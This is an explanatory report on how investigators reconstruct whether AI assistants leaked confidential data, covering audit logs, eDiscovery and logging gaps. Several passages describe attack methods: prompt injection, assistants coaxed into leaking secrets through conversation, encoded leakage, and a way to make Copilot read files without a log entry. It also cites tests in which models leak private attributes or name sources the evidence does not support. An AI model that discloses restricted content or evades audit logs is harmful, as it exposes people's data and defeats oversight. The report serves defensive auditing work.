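# Forensic auditing of information disclosure by deployed AI assistants

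## What counts as a disclosure by an assistant, and why can it go unnoticed?

Forensic auditing of information disclosure means establishing, after the fact, whether an AI assistant gave someone information they should not have received, what the information was and who got it. An *assistant* here is a deployed product built on a language model that answers users and may also read documents, call other software ("tools") or keep a memory of earlier conversations. For example, Microsoft 365 Copilot works inside Word, Outlook and other office programs and draws on a company's emails, files and chats. Leaks from an assistant are hard to find because they look like its normal fluent, helpful answers to questions that users are free to ask.

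In a hypothetical case, an employee asks the company's assistant whether to renew the lease on a flat near the Leeds office. The assistant recommends a short lease because the office closes in March. The closure is real but unannounced, and the assistant found it in a board memo that the employee has no permission to open. The answer repeats no sentence from the memo, and the employee may not realise that the closure is a secret.

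### How restricted content gets into an answer

A language model cannot read a company's files on its own, so other software has to fetch the relevant material and pass it to the model. According to Microsoft, Copilot searches the emails, chats and documents that the user may open, adds what it finds to the user's prompt, and returns the response that the model writes from this enlarged prompt. *Retrieval* is the step in which an assistant fetches documents and places them in the model's input. The *context* is everything the model receives for one answer, including instructions, conversation, retrieved documents and tool results.

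Restricted content can reach an assistant through the operator's instructions, retrieval, or tools. The operator's standing instructions sometimes contain things that users should not see, such as a confidential pricing rule. Retrieval is the main route in a workplace, and it is hard to control beforehand because, as *Privacy Conductor* (2026) notes, an agent that chooses its own searches will touch documents that nobody can list in advance. Tools bring in calendar entries or database rows, but they also carry content out, because the assistant has to send a tool some text to work on. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) holds that permission to read something in the context does not include permission to pass it to a third party's tool. An assistant can therefore disclose restricted content through a tool call even when the answer the user reads contains nothing improper.

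Memory lets a fact from one conversation surface in another. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026) likens this to "context collapse", the merging of previously separate audiences, except that here the merging happens over time. Stored summaries can also keep a sensitive fact but drop the restriction on sharing it, so the next agent has no sign that one ever applied. *Facts Without Rules* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) measured this loss in 36 coordination scenarios where one AI agent summarises an exchange for the next. The original exchanges contained explicit limits on sensitive facts, such as "do not mention the appointment". On a scale from 0 (all limits lost) to 1 (every limit preserved word for word), free-form summaries scored about 0.80. Capping summaries at 25 words lowered the score to about 0.57, although they kept almost all the times, names and decisions needed for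 the job.

The last source of disclosure is the model's training data. Models can memorise parts of the text they learned from, and *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII* (2026) reports recovering memorised personal data in several languages. Microsoft states that Copilot customers' prompts, responses and retrieved data do not train the underlying models, which would prevent such disclosure of a company's own documents. A model that a firm trains on its own files could still disclose parts of them.

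### Who is entitled to what

*Restricted content* is information that the person receiving the answer is not entitled to get from the assistant. A *disclosure* is an answer or action that gives that person restricted content, whether copied, paraphrased or implied. Both definitions depend on who the recipient is. For example, "The Leeds office closes in March" is a proper answer to the company secretary who is drafting the announcement, but a disclosure to an employee who is not entitled to that information.

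The theory behind this idea is contextual integrity, which Helen Nissenbaum published in 2004 and which most research on this subject now uses. It holds that privacy depends on whether a flow of information suits its setting. Five things describe a flow: the person the information is about, the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the condition under which it moves (in confidence, say, or only to arrange a delivery). A change in any of them can make a proper flow improper. *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity* (2026) reduces this to two tests, allowing sharing only if the situation calls for the information and the asker's role in that situation entitles them to it. A role held elsewhere does not count, so a payroll officer may look up a colleague's salary to correct a payslip but not to settle a bet.

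People disagree about such cases, as *Say Something Else* (2026) points out, so an auditor needs a written rule. In *Disclosure Audits for LLM Agents*, Das, Sandler and Fioretto (2025) gave their test assistants a list that marked every item in a person's file as appropriate or inappropriate to reveal for the task at hand. A scheduling assistant could reveal the free slots in a calendar but no details of the owner's other job interviews. A real company is unlikely to have such a complete list. File permissions are the obvious substitute, but a rough one, because they record what the system lets a person open, which may be much more than anyone meant that person to see.

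### Copied, paraphrased, implied and encoded disclosures

A copied disclosure reproduces the protected text. The Leeds answer is a paraphrased disclosure because it states the memo's fact in other words. If the assistant had only advised a lease ending in March, without giving a reason, the disclosure would have been implied, because the employee could have worked out the rest. An encoded disclosure puts the fact in a form that somebody has to decode, such as a cipher or a pattern in a list of numbers.

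Definitions in the research differ mainly in how far down this list they go. Das and colleagues count a leak as explicit when a reply gives the protected value, and as implicit when the conversation lets an outside reader predict it with high confidence. In their example of an implicit leak, a reply mentions a prescription for sertraline and repeated psychotherapy sessions, which make a diagnosis of depression clear. Feng and Stiller (2026), in *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, count paraphrases, translations and encodings only if an efficient procedure can recognise the protected content in them. This limit is sensible for a mathematical treatment, but it leaves out some of what a knowledgeable colleague might guess.

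Implied disclosure is common even when nobody is trying to extract information. In *InferPriv*, Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026) gave five recent models the stored memories of invented users, including records that pointed to one sensitive attribute such as diabetes, a religion or money trouble. The models then wrote routine messages on the user's behalf, such as a hotel booking. A second model read only the message and guessed the sender's private attributes. To allow for lucky guesses, the researchers repeated the test without the sensitive records and subtracted the result. They excluded tasks that required the sensitive detail. They drew five replies for each case and counted a leak if any of them gave the attribute away.

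With an instruction not to overshare, three of the five models named the attribute in under 1% of cases. The guesser still identified it within three guesses in 25.2% of cases for GPT-6.1 Sol, 16.3% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 16.2% for Claude Sonnet 5.5. A request for a minibar fridge to hold temperature-sensitive medication was enough of a clue. More reasoning did not help much. Without the instruction, raising GPT-6.1 Sol's reasoning effort from low to high cut direct naming from 18.1% to 4.9%, but correct first guesses fell only from 42.2% to 35.4%. Whether the stored records named the condition also made little difference, so an auditor who searched both the memory and the message for "diabetes" could find nothing.

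The guesser behind these figures was a model, and human recipients may notice less. The test for direct naming also relied on a list of words, so it counted "keep kosher" as an implied disclosure of Judaism, though many readers would call it a plain statement. There is no sharp line between paraphrase and implication, so the size of each category depends on where a study draws it.

A model can disclose information in encoded form without intending to. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) reports that eight models holding a secret number refused all 160 direct requests for it, made using five prompts and four different secrets. Yet decoders could still pick up information about the number from harmless-looking text in which a person would have seen no disclosure. Huang and colleagues explain that such decoders learn from outputs produced with known secrets.

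### Faults, over-broad permissions and hostile prompts

In the best-known recent fault, in early 2026, Copilot Chat summarised some emails labelled "confidential" even though companies had set data loss prevention policies, rules that told Copilot not to use them. Customers reported the problem on 21 January, according to Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026). In an advisory of 3 February, Microsoft blamed a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up items in the Sent Items and Drafts folders despite their labels. Microsoft was rolling out a fix by 10 February.

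In ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*, a Microsoft spokesperson says that the emails were ones the user had written, that a configuration update had gone out to customers worldwide, and that the fault "did not provide anyone access to information they weren't already authorized to see". The spokesperson also said that data protection policies had "remained intact", which is hard to reconcile with a policy that failed to keep labelled emails out of Copilot's answers. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* adds that the two folders presumably held whole threads, including other people's messages. When Office Watch's *Microsoft Copilot Bug Read Confidential Emails Without Permission* appeared, Microsoft had not said how many customers the fault affected.

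This is a borderline case of disclosure in the sense used here. The users could open the emails themselves, but their employers had decided that they should not get the contents through Copilot. No stranger is known to have read anything. Still, it is a good example of how such a fault can go unnoticed. The writer at Office365ITPros, a site for Microsoft 365 administrators, had noticed nothing until a reader commented. The writer learned from the advisory that the site's own account was affected, but could no longer reproduce the problem because the fix had already arrived.

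An assistant can disclose confidential information without malfunctioning if the user's permissions are too broad. Copilot respects the user's access rights, but these are often wider than anyone intended, so Microsoft calls oversharing one of the most common risks in deploying it. At a conference session, Microsoft gave the example of a question about the organisation chart that brings up a confidential reorganisation. John (2026), in *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke*, reports on a comic sketch with nearly the same plot and asks whether this happens in real life. Michael Bargury, co-founder of the security firm Zenity, told John that the firm had seen "many cases" of agents revealing material information to employees who should not have had it. Zenity sells monitoring for AI agents and Bargury named no case, so his remark is weak evidence of how often this occurs.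 But he explains persuasively that badly protected files used to be safe in practice because finding them took a person hours of searching, whereas an assistant does not get tired.

In a hostile prompt, someone tries to make the assistant disclose content. The attacker may be an outsider who plants instructions where the assistant will process them. Fortune (2025) reported a flaw of this kind in Copilot, EchoLeak, which Microsoft said it had fixed before any customer was affected. A second flaw, SearchLeak, could expose emails and authentication codes through crafted web links until Microsoft patched it, according to OECD's *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026). The attacker may also be a patient ordinary user. Das and colleagues had a model coax protected facts out of assistants through polite, plausible conversation, and it succeeded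 in up to 75% of the conversations tested, mostly within ten to twenty exchanges.

### What an investigator has to go on

A conventional intruder has to get into a system, explore it and take data out, and investigators know to look for signs of each stage, such as odd logins, malware and unusual data transfers. After intruders forged login credentials in one campaign, the US cybersecurity agency CISA told defenders to monitor for anomalous logins (*Supply Chain Compromise Detecting APT Activity from known TTPs*).

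The Leeds case offers nothing of the kind. The employee signed in normally and asked the kind of question the assistant is meant to answer. The assistant replied with a few lines of chat, which need not stand out, since text that leaks information can be similar in meaning to text from authorised use. The employee has no reason to complain because the advice was sound.

That leaves the assistant's own records. An *audit log* records who used the assistant, when, and which resources it accessed, often without the text. A *trace* is the full record of one interaction, including the prompt, retrieved documents, tool calls and answer. In the Leeds case, an audit log might show that the assistant opened a board memo while serving an employee outside the board, but only the trace would show what it then told the employee.

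Investigators can run detectors over the stored answers. An *output classifier* is software that labels an answer as containing or not containing a kind of sensitive content, and a *model judge* is a language model asked to decide whether an answer discloses something. *Secret-aware* detectors can compare the answer with the protected content, while *secret-blind* detectors lack that content and, in the Leeds case, would have only some housing advice to examine. An organisation can also add markers beforehand. A *canary token* is a unique planted string or fake record that should never appear in a legitimate answer. A *watermark* is a statistical pattern that is placed in text by biasing word choice and that a test can later detect.

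Three figures describe a detector's performance. *Recall* is the share of real disclosures that it flags, the *false positive rate* is the share of harmless answers that it flags, and *precision* is the share of flagged answers that are real disclosures. Suppose that 10,000 answers include 10 disclosures, and a detector flags 8 of those along with 92 harmless answers. Its recall is 80% and its false positive rate is below 1%, but its precision is only 8%, so somebody has to read all 100 flagged answers to find the 8 disclosures.

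## What do the logs record, and what can be reconstructed from them?

A single question to an assistant leaves records in several systems. One may record the sign-in, another that a conversation took place, and another the text of the conversation. An investigator has to join these records by user, time and message number to find out what somebody learned and from which document.

### The layers of record

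Sign-in records come from the service that checks users' identities and help to establish who received an answer. *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365*, from the log-analysis software maker Splunk, works through some entries from a test installation. In one, the user had passed a multi-factor check but was on a device that the company did not manage. Another shows the same user on a different machine a short time later. Switching machines is ordinary, but it could also mean that two people share the account, which matters if the account received something secret.

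An investigator who starts from a secret document can use the metadata audit log to find the few conversations in which the assistant accessed that document.

The stored prompt and answer show what the assistant passed on. They are also evidence of the user's intent, because a user who asked for a list of unannounced office closures is more likely to have been seeking confidential information than one who asked about a flat.

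Records of retrieved documents show where a disclosed fact could have come from. Some systems keep the passage the model was given, while others keep only a reference to the file. With only a reference, the investigator has to recover the file as it was when the system retrieved it and work out which part the model was given.

Records of tool calls show whether restricted content left by that route, but a log may record a call without the details an auditor needs. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a database call logged without the query or the data returned. It therefore proposes measuring separately the share of relevant actions that the log records and the share of necessary fields that it keeps for each action. Copilot's audit log lacks such details for web searches. According to Microsoft, the value "BingWebSearch" in a record means that Copilot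 consulted the public web, but the record has no field for the search terms, which are the part that left the company.

An investigator can use the model version to identify which system to test when trying to reproduce an answer. It can also help date a fault, for example if improper answers began on the day the operator changed models. Copilot's record has a field for the model's name, version and publisher. The activity table that Microsoft provides for security teams has one for at least the name and version.

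### Copilot's audit record field by field

Purview, Microsoft's compliance service, automatically creates an audit record when someone uses Copilot, as long as the organisation has auditing turned on. According to Topedia's blog post *Auditing Copilot agent changes with Microsoft Purview* (2026), audit data is kept for up to 180 days, or up to 365 days with an E5 licence.

The AccessedResources field lists the files, emails and other items that Copilot accessed to answer. Each item can have an identifier, a name, an address and an action such as read, create or modify. A status value shows whether the access succeeded, and if a policy blocked or restricted it, further details name the policy. Success means only that Copilot opened the item, so the user may still not have been entitled to its contents.

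Each item in that list has its own SensitivityLabelId field, which identifies a label such as "Confidential" by a long string that the investigator has to look up. If nobody labelled the board memo in the Leeds example, the field would be empty and a search for labelled documents would miss the memo.

The XPIADetected field also applies to a single item. XPIA stands for cross prompt injection attack, which means instructions planted in a document or email. A value of "true" means that Microsoft's software detected such an attack in that item, so an investigator can use the field to find the file that carried the instructions.

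The Messages field lists the prompt and any responses, with an identifier for each and a marker that separates prompts from responses, but it does not contain their text. The field also includes JailbreakDetected, which is true if the software detected an attempt in the prompt to make the model ignore its rules. There is also a value for the message's size, but Microsoft does not currently use it, so an investigator cannot tell from the audit record how long the answer was.

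Two sample records from December 2023 in Microsoft's *Copilot interaction events overview* show why searching a single field is risky. In one, a user works with Copilot in Word with a document called AboutElephants.docx open. AccessedResources is empty, and the document's name appears only under Contexts, the field for the item in which the user was working. An investigator who searched only AccessedResources for that document would miss the conversation. The other record lists a labelled document as read and shows a web search, but does not show what information from either went into the answer.

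The two Microsoft pages also describe AccessedResources differently. The overview describes it as a list of the files Copilot "used" to respond, whereas the more detailed page has "accessed". For an audit, "accessed" is the safer reading, because an assistant can open a document without using any of it.

### Where Microsoft keeps the text

Microsoft stores Copilot's prompts and responses in the user's mailbox, not in the audit log. Splunk compares this to email, since the log also leaves out subject lines and message bodies. Prompts can be private, and if the log contained them, an attacker who took over an administrator's account could collect them there. Neither sample record contains any prompt content. A post on Microsoft's community site lists "prompt content" as part of the audit log, but Microsoft's guidance for investigators contradicts it.

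To get the text, an investigator uses eDiscovery, the Purview tool for finding and preserving material for legal cases. The investigator, who must belong to the eDiscovery Manager role group, opens a case and searches the relevant mailboxes for Copilot activity, filtering by date or keyword. The results can link an answer to its sources more closely than the audit record does. *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2025) describes one stored item that held both the list of files Copilot had consulted and the full response, in an easily reversed encoding. It also mentions a programming interface, aiInteractionHistory, as another way to get details of an interaction.

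The same eDiscovery workflow can delete the text. Microsoft offers this for cases where confidential material has spread through AI activity, and limits it to ten items per mailbox at a time. Deleted items stay in a hidden folder for at least a day before a regular job removes them permanently. The user is not notified. An administrator who deletes leaked material before exporting the conversation will destroy the best evidence of what the assistant disclosed. Deleting a conversation does not delete any Copilot memory of it, because Microsoft stores memories separately, as a type of contact. A leaked fact may therefore remain in the memories, so an investigator should search them too.

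### Microsoft's playbook for investigators

In June 2026 Microsoft published *See What Happened*, a playbook for investigating Copilot and Azure AI, its cloud service for building AI applications. Microsoft's announcement describes three steps, called scope, context and signal. The investigator first establishes who used which service and when (scope), then works out what the assistant accessed, what data it may have exposed and whether this fits the expected pattern of work (context). Finally, the investigator reviews automatic alerts about such things as prompt injection, unusual use or exposed credentials, and judges them against the activity around them (signal).

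TechInformed reports that the investigator queries a table called CopilotActivity to build a timeline of a user's interactions, and collects the files, emails and calendar items that each interaction referenced. The playbook calls these the "blast radius" and advises checking unusual access against the company's data loss prevention or classification systems. It also states that "Audit logs do not store full prompt and response text", and directs investigators to eDiscovery or to DSPM for AI, another Purview tool, for that text.

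The playbook treats JailbreakDetected as a sign of a possible attack that still needs confirming. More than 50 Copilot events by one user in an hour is worth checking, but a power user, an automated workflow or a test can produce the same pattern. For Azure AI, the playbook includes a search for an alert that credentials appeared in a model's response, together with somebody listing access keys within an hour. That combination can suggest that a recipient used the disclosed information, which the conversation record alone would not show. The playbook also includes a search for agents that people can use without signing in, because their activity is harder to trace to a named person.

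Checking the alerts last suits a case like the Leeds one, which would probably trigger none. However, starting with users is awkward when there is no suspect. It may then be quicker to start with the document, by exporting the Copilot records for the period and filtering them for the memo's identifier.

The "blast radius" can be too large because it includes documents that the assistant opened but did not use. It can also be too small if the investigator builds it from AccessedResources alone, as the Word sample shows.

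Following the whole playbook requires Microsoft's Purview, Defender for Cloud Apps, Defender XDR and Sentinel (a service for storing and searching security logs). A company with only the standard audit log and eDiscovery can still establish who used Copilot, what it opened and what it answered, but with more manual work.

### The Leeds case reconstructed from a log

Suppose the company in the Leeds example keeps records like Copilot's. Staff have started talking about the closure, and the company secretary wants to know whether the assistant disclosed it. A search for the board memo's identifier finds one conversation by someone outside the board, an employee called Marsh. The entries below are invented.

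| Time | Record | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 09:02 | Sign-in | User: Marsh. Managed laptop. Multi-factor check passed. |
| 09:14 | Audit log, Messages | 5101 (prompt), 5102 (response). JailbreakDetected: false. |
| 09:14 | Audit log, AccessedResources | Board-memo.docx. Action: read. Status: success. SensitivityLabelId: none. XPIADetected: false. |
| 09:14 | Audit log, AccessedResources | Relocation-policy.pdf. Action: read. Status: success. SensitivityLabelId: none. XPIADetected: false. |

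If the log is sound, these entries prove that the assistant read the board memo while answering a question from Marsh's account. The laptop and the multi-factor check make it likely that Marsh was the person asking. The company's permission settings, which are a separate record, show that Marsh was not allowed to open the memo. The assistant therefore read a document it should not have used for this employee, and the company has a fault to fix regardless of what the answer contained.

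The entries do not prove a disclosure, because they would be the same whether the assistant stated the March closure, implied it through the lease dates, or ignored the memo and gave general advice about break clauses. The last answer would have told Marsh nothing restricted.

To find out, the investigator has to fetch message 5102 from Marsh's mailbox. If it contains the sentence about March, the company knows what the assistant disclosed, when, and to which account. Message 5101 shows that Marsh asked about renewing a lease and was not looking for secrets. The investigator still has to rule out that the assistant took the date from the relocation policy, or made it up and happened to be right. These records also can't show whether Marsh repeated the news to anyone.

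If message 5102 no longer exists, the question may have no answer. Nian and colleagues generalize this limit. Checking a rule by machine requires certain fields of the record, and if one of them is missing from every step that bears on the rule, the result is "undecidable" rather than "complied" or "violated", however many other events the log contains. In the Leeds case, checking the rule "do not open board memos for staff outside the board" requires only the user, the resource and a list of board members, and the audit log shows a violation. Checking the rule "do not tell those staff what the memos contain" requires the text of the answer, which is not in the audit log, so the log cannot show whether that rule was broken.

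### What other providers keep

Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that companies use to run models in their own applications, can store far more than Copilot's audit log. AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3* explains that Bedrock's invocation logging can collect the full request and response. The request contains whatever the application put into the model's context, so the log of a Leeds assistant built on Bedrock would hold the text of the memo passage that the model received, as well as the answer.

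This logging is off by default, and the customer has to set up storage for it in its own account. It covers only calls through the bedrock-runtime endpoint. Requests or responses larger than 100 KB do not fit in the log entry and go to S3, Amazon's file storage, as separate objects. Retrieved documents can easily make a request that large, so a company that uses only CloudWatch, Amazon's log service, also needs an S3 location to keep the full record of long contexts.

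Bedrock's log also may not show who received an answer. It automatically records the identity that called the model, but in a company assistant this may be the application's own account, shared by all employees. Developers can tag each request with the employee's identity. If they did not, the investigator has to match the times in the log against the application's records.

Anthropic separates events from text, much as Microsoft does. A sample event in Anthropic's *Compliance API* records that a user created a chat, along with the user's email address, IP address and browser, and the chat's identifier. These events form the Activity Feed, which contains no prompts or answers. The *Compliance API FAQ* says that recording starts only when the organisation turns the interface on and that earlier activity cannot be recovered. A company that turns it on after discovering a leak will therefore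 find no events from the time of the leak. A simpler Anthropic export covers the past 180 days, but it also gives only identifiers for chats.

Customers of Claude Enterprise, Anthropic's product for large organisations, can retrieve the text through other parts of the same interface. For agent products such as Cowork and Claude Code, the interface returns transcripts with prompts, answers, tool calls and tool results. These transcripts include text that Claude read from a file through a tool, so an investigator could see the passage as well as the file's name. By default, the interface cuts off each tool entry at 10,000 bytes, which could omit a crucial paragraph of a memo, but the caller can request up to about 1 MiB.

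According to Anthropic's *Design your compliance integration*, these transcripts omit images, tool definitions and the model's reasoning. For sessions on a user's own machine, they also omit the operator's standing instructions. The interface returns no prompts or answers from an application that a company has built with an ordinary Claude API key, so its developers have to keep their own records. Anthropic advises companies to store exported records with the query, the time and a hash, which is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. Anthropic also logs each use of the interface, so a company can check who has read the records.

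OpenAI's compliance interface for ChatGPT Enterprise gives workspace owners access to conversations, uploaded files, memories and the configuration of custom assistants. OpenAI keeps data on its Compliance Logs Platform for only 30 days and tells customers who need it for longer to download it continuously.

| Record | Contents | On by default? | Kept for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot audit log (Microsoft) | User, time, resources and message identifiers, without text | Yes, if the organisation has auditing on | Up to 180 days, or 365 with E5, according to Topedia |
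| Copilot messages (Microsoft) | Prompts and responses | Yes, in the user's mailbox | Depends on the company's retention policies and deletions |
| Bedrock invocation log (AWS) | Full requests and responses | No | Until the customer deletes the logging configuration |
| Claude Activity Feed (Anthropic) | Events and identifiers, without text | No | Six years |
| Claude Enterprise chats (Anthropic) | Prompts, answers and files | Yes | Indefinitely unless someone deletes them; a custom limit must be at least 30 days |
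| ChatGPT Enterprise chats (OpenAI) | Conversations | Yes | Indefinitely unless the user deletes them; a custom limit must be at least 90 days |

Default logging settings greatly affect what an investigator finds. A company that uses Copilot, Claude Enterprise or ChatGPT Enterprise will probably have the text of a recent answer without planning for it, but a company that built its own assistant on Bedrock will have no text from Bedrock unless someone turned logging on. With logging on, the Bedrock record may be better because it includes the input given to the model.

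### How reliable is the reconstruction?

There seems to be no published test of how complete these commercial logs are, or of how often human investigators reach the right conclusion from them. Nian and colleagues propose measures of completeness but do not apply them to the products above. They also report on an experimental layer that intercepts an agent's tool calls and records each call's full arguments and output. It added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, so speed is not a good reason to omit these details.

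The closest thing to a test of log investigation used language models in place of people. In *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026) had two models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 4.6, reconstruct 64 actions from the logs of saved runs of AI agents in a simulated bank. In one case, an agent read a bill and then sent money to the account number on it. The models had to identify which earlier records contained the account number, and which of those the agent had cited as the basis for its action.

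The agents cited their inputs by short labels such as "in-3". In some versions of the test, the researchers withheld the table that matched labels to records. The records given to the model still showed that the bill contained the account number, but not that "in-3" meant the bill. In 28 cases, the question could not be settled without the table, and the correct response was to say so. Sonnet named a source anyway in 26 of them, and in 22 it happened to be right. Luna did so in 21 and was right in 12. When the researchers supplied the table, Sonnet gave a correct and supported answer in 24 of the 28 cases and Luna in 21. A simple matching program with the same records made no mistakes, with or without the table.

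Yun and colleagues also found that adding the agent's own written account of its actions to the tool log did not help the models find where a value had come from. Without the bank user's original request, Luna found the full set of earlier records in 60 of 64 cases from the tool log alone and in 55 with the account added, while Sonnet did so in 64 and 63. The differences are small and all the cases came from 13 tasks in one simulated bank, so the results do not show that such accounts do harm.

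Sonnet's correct guesses show a risk of using a model to write up an investigation. In most leaks one source will look obvious, and a model will often name it and be right, so a reviewer who only checks whether the conclusion is plausible will not notice that the evidence is missing. In the Leeds case, the audit log lists the memo and the stored answer mentions March, but neither record shows that the answer took this detail from the memo. A careful report would state as proven that the assistant read the memo and told Marsh about the closure. It would present the memo as the likely source and say what further evidence would confirm it.

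## Where do the logs fail?

The reconstruction of the Leeds case works only if the log is complete and unaltered. A log can fail because the software never wrote an entry, or because nobody recorded the channel that carried the information. The record may also exist but belong to another company or an employee, or somebody may have altered it afterwards. A well-designed log can show that it was altered, but an investigator has to look outside the log to find the other failures.

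### Entries never written

On 4 July 2025, Zack Korman, chief technology officer of the security-training company Pistachio, was testing a feature that relied on Copilot's audit log. He noticed that Copilot sometimes summarised a file without the log showing that it had opened one. In Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, he explains that this could happen by chance, but that a user could also cause it deliberately for any file.

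Korman describes the resulting log as empty, while Office 365 for IT Pros says that Copilot's audit event did not capture the file's name. In the Leeds case, such a record would still show that Marsh used Copilot at 09:14, but a search for the board memo's identifier would find nothing. Ordinary file records would not have shown the read either, because Microsoft logs a read by Copilot as a Copilot interaction, not as file access by the user.

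Korman reported the fault to Microsoft at once. The company began trying to reproduce it on 7 July, and by 10 July Copilot's behaviour had changed, but Microsoft had not explained the change to him. On 2 August Microsoft told him that a full fix would follow on 17 August and that he could publish from 18 August. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218* also dates the fix to 17 August.

Microsoft did not issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue that companies use to track security flaws. It first told Korman that customers did not need to act, then that it had rated the fault "important", not "critical". According to heise online's *AI assistant*, Microsoft had promised about a year earlier to issue CVEs for critical faults in its cloud services even where customers had nothing to install. Korman accepts that the decision fits this policy but thinks the policy is wrong. On 14 August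 Microsoft told him it did not plan to notify customers either.

The rating makes some sense as a measure of what an attacker could read, since Copilot opens only files that the signed-in user may open. But customers who relied on the log as evidence needed to know about the fault. Without a notice, a company investigating a leak in July 2025 could have cleared an employee because the log had no record of access to the document.

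Michael Bargury of Zenity had described the gap at the Black Hat security conference in August 2024, before Korman's report and a year before the fix. Nobody has published an estimate of how many entries lack a file name. Korman could not show an example of the fault occurring by chance, because Copilot had shortened his chat history.

Office 365 for IT Pros tested the fix on 22 August 2025 and found that the audit record now listed the files Copilot had reviewed. The test covered one request in one organisation, and no broader test seems to have followed. Under Microsoft's usual retention periods, entries from before the fix have now expired. But a company that exported them for a lawsuit or an inquiry still has them, and should treat a missing file name as inconclusive. The same caution applies to older records of Copilot in meetings, because Microsoft acknowledges in *AccessedResources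 field populated in Purview for Meeting Copilot Interactions* that the list of accessed files was empty in these records until an update in March 2024.

A log of administrators' actions can have gaps too. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) reports that four kinds of change to agents in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building custom agents, left no entry in August and September 2025. They were removing an agent's sign-in requirement, sharing it with more users, publishing a new version, and changing the settings of App Insights, a monitoring service that can store the agent's conversations.

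Together, these gaps could hide an entire leak. Someone with editing rights could have opened an agent to anonymous users, turned off its conversation recording and published it, all without creating an audit entry. Copilot's usual interaction record would not have covered the conversations either, because it requires a signed-in user. Datadog Security Labs describes this as a possible attack and does not report that anyone carried it out.

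Microsoft rated this fault "important" as well, and all four changes produced entries when Datadog retested in October 2025. In November, entries for the sign-in and App Insights changes were missing again. Logging of both changes was still unreliable in March 2026, when Microsoft's engineers said they could not reproduce the problem. Datadog sells security monitoring, so it benefits from such findings, but it published its method and a dated account of its exchanges with Microsoft.

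Other entries are missing because of a setting or a licence. Microsoft leaves auditing off by default for its small-business licences, including Business Basic, Standard and Premium, so a small firm may discover after a leak that it has no audit log. Even when an audit entry exists, the text of the prompt and response can be missing. Purview's view of AI activity doesn't show this text for users whose mailbox is not in Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service, or for the meeting notes that Microsoft's Facilitator agent writes.

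Datadog's researchers looked for such gaps by carrying out a list of actions that Microsoft documents as logged, waiting 24 hours for delayed entries and comparing the log with the list. To test an assistant's log like this, an organisation can have a test account ask about known files in many different ways and check that every file appears. It needs to repeat the test regularly because entries can disappear again after a fix. The dated results also give an investigator some evidence of what the log was recording at the time of a leak.

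### Channels never recorded

Some assistants divide a task among several agents, which exchange messages before one of them answers the user. A log of only prompts and answers omits those messages. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) measured how often the messages contain sensitive data that the task does not require.

The researchers wrote 1,000 scenarios, divided equally among healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. Each scenario has a task, a set of sensitive fields (typically 29) and a list of the fields the task requires (typically three). To schedule an appointment, for example, an agent needs the patient's name and preferences but not the diagnosis. Half the scenarios also include an attack, such as a malicious instruction in a document.

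Five models, all now old, ran every scenario both as a single agent and as a pair in which a coordinator delegates work to a second agent. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral's Mistral Large. The researchers excluded 21 failed or incomplete runs, which left 4,979 traces, each covering both setups. They counted a leak if a channel contained any field not on the list, whether copied or paraphrased, and used a model judge to find the paraphrases.

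| Channel | Runs with a leak |
|---|---|
| Final answer, single agent | 43.2% |
| Final answer, two agents | 27.2% |
| Messages between the two agents | 68.8% |
| Memory shared by the two agents | 46.7% |
| Any of the three two-agent channels | 68.9% |

In 2,076 runs, the final answer contained no leak but the messages or memory did. These were 41.7% of all runs, including those without any leak, although the paper says that audits of answers alone "miss 41.7% of violations". Such an audit would have missed about 60% of the roughly 3,430 two-agent runs that leaked somewhere.

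Recording the messages would have closed almost all of this gap, because shared memory never contained a leak unless the messages or the answer did too. An organisation that can add only one channel to its logs should therefore probably choose the messages.

All five models leaked more often in messages than in answers, but the size of the gap varied a lot. Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaked in 3.3% of answers and 28.1% of messages, compared with 47.5% and 96.2% for Mistral Large. Current models may have quite different rates.

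The leak rate also depended on the set-up. In a smaller test of four agent frameworks without attacks, 28% to 35% of runs had a leak in the messages, compared with 69.3% in the main test's scenarios without attacks. Attacks therefore cannot explain this difference, although El Yagoubi and colleagues attribute the main test's higher rate to them.

These figures also depend on a strict definition of a leak, based on data minimisation, the principle that each part of a system should receive only the data it needs. In one healthcare workflow, a scheduling agent gave the user an appointment confirmation that leaked nothing, but sent the patient's complete medical record to a second agent. The benchmark counts this as a leak even if no person reads the message.

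El Yagoubi and colleagues give two reasons for being so strict. Privacy rules such as the EU's GDPR can require an organisation to limit how it uses data internally as well as how it releases it. Unneeded copies are also a risk because a compromised agent could pass them on or a system could keep them longer than intended. The researchers do not claim that every such message is a breach of confidentiality.

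A looser definition would count a leak only when restricted content reaches a person who is not entitled to it. None of the 2,076 runs would then count if nobody unauthorised could read the messages or the memory, and an audit of the answers would have missed nothing in these channels. Some of the runs would count if unauthorised staff could read stored messages, or if the second agent belonged to another company. The true figure for a given organisation therefore lies between zero and 41.7%, depending on who can read its agents' messages. The benchmark does not model that access.

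Data sent to an outside tool is harder to dismiss because it leaves the organisation. In a smaller sample of 100 scenarios per model, agents sent sensitive data to external tools in 62% to 86% of cases. Sensitive data appeared even more often in the system logs than in the tool calls (85% versus 74% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet), because the logs included the agents' written reasoning. Recording these channels therefore creates another store of restricted content, and the organisation has to control who can read it.

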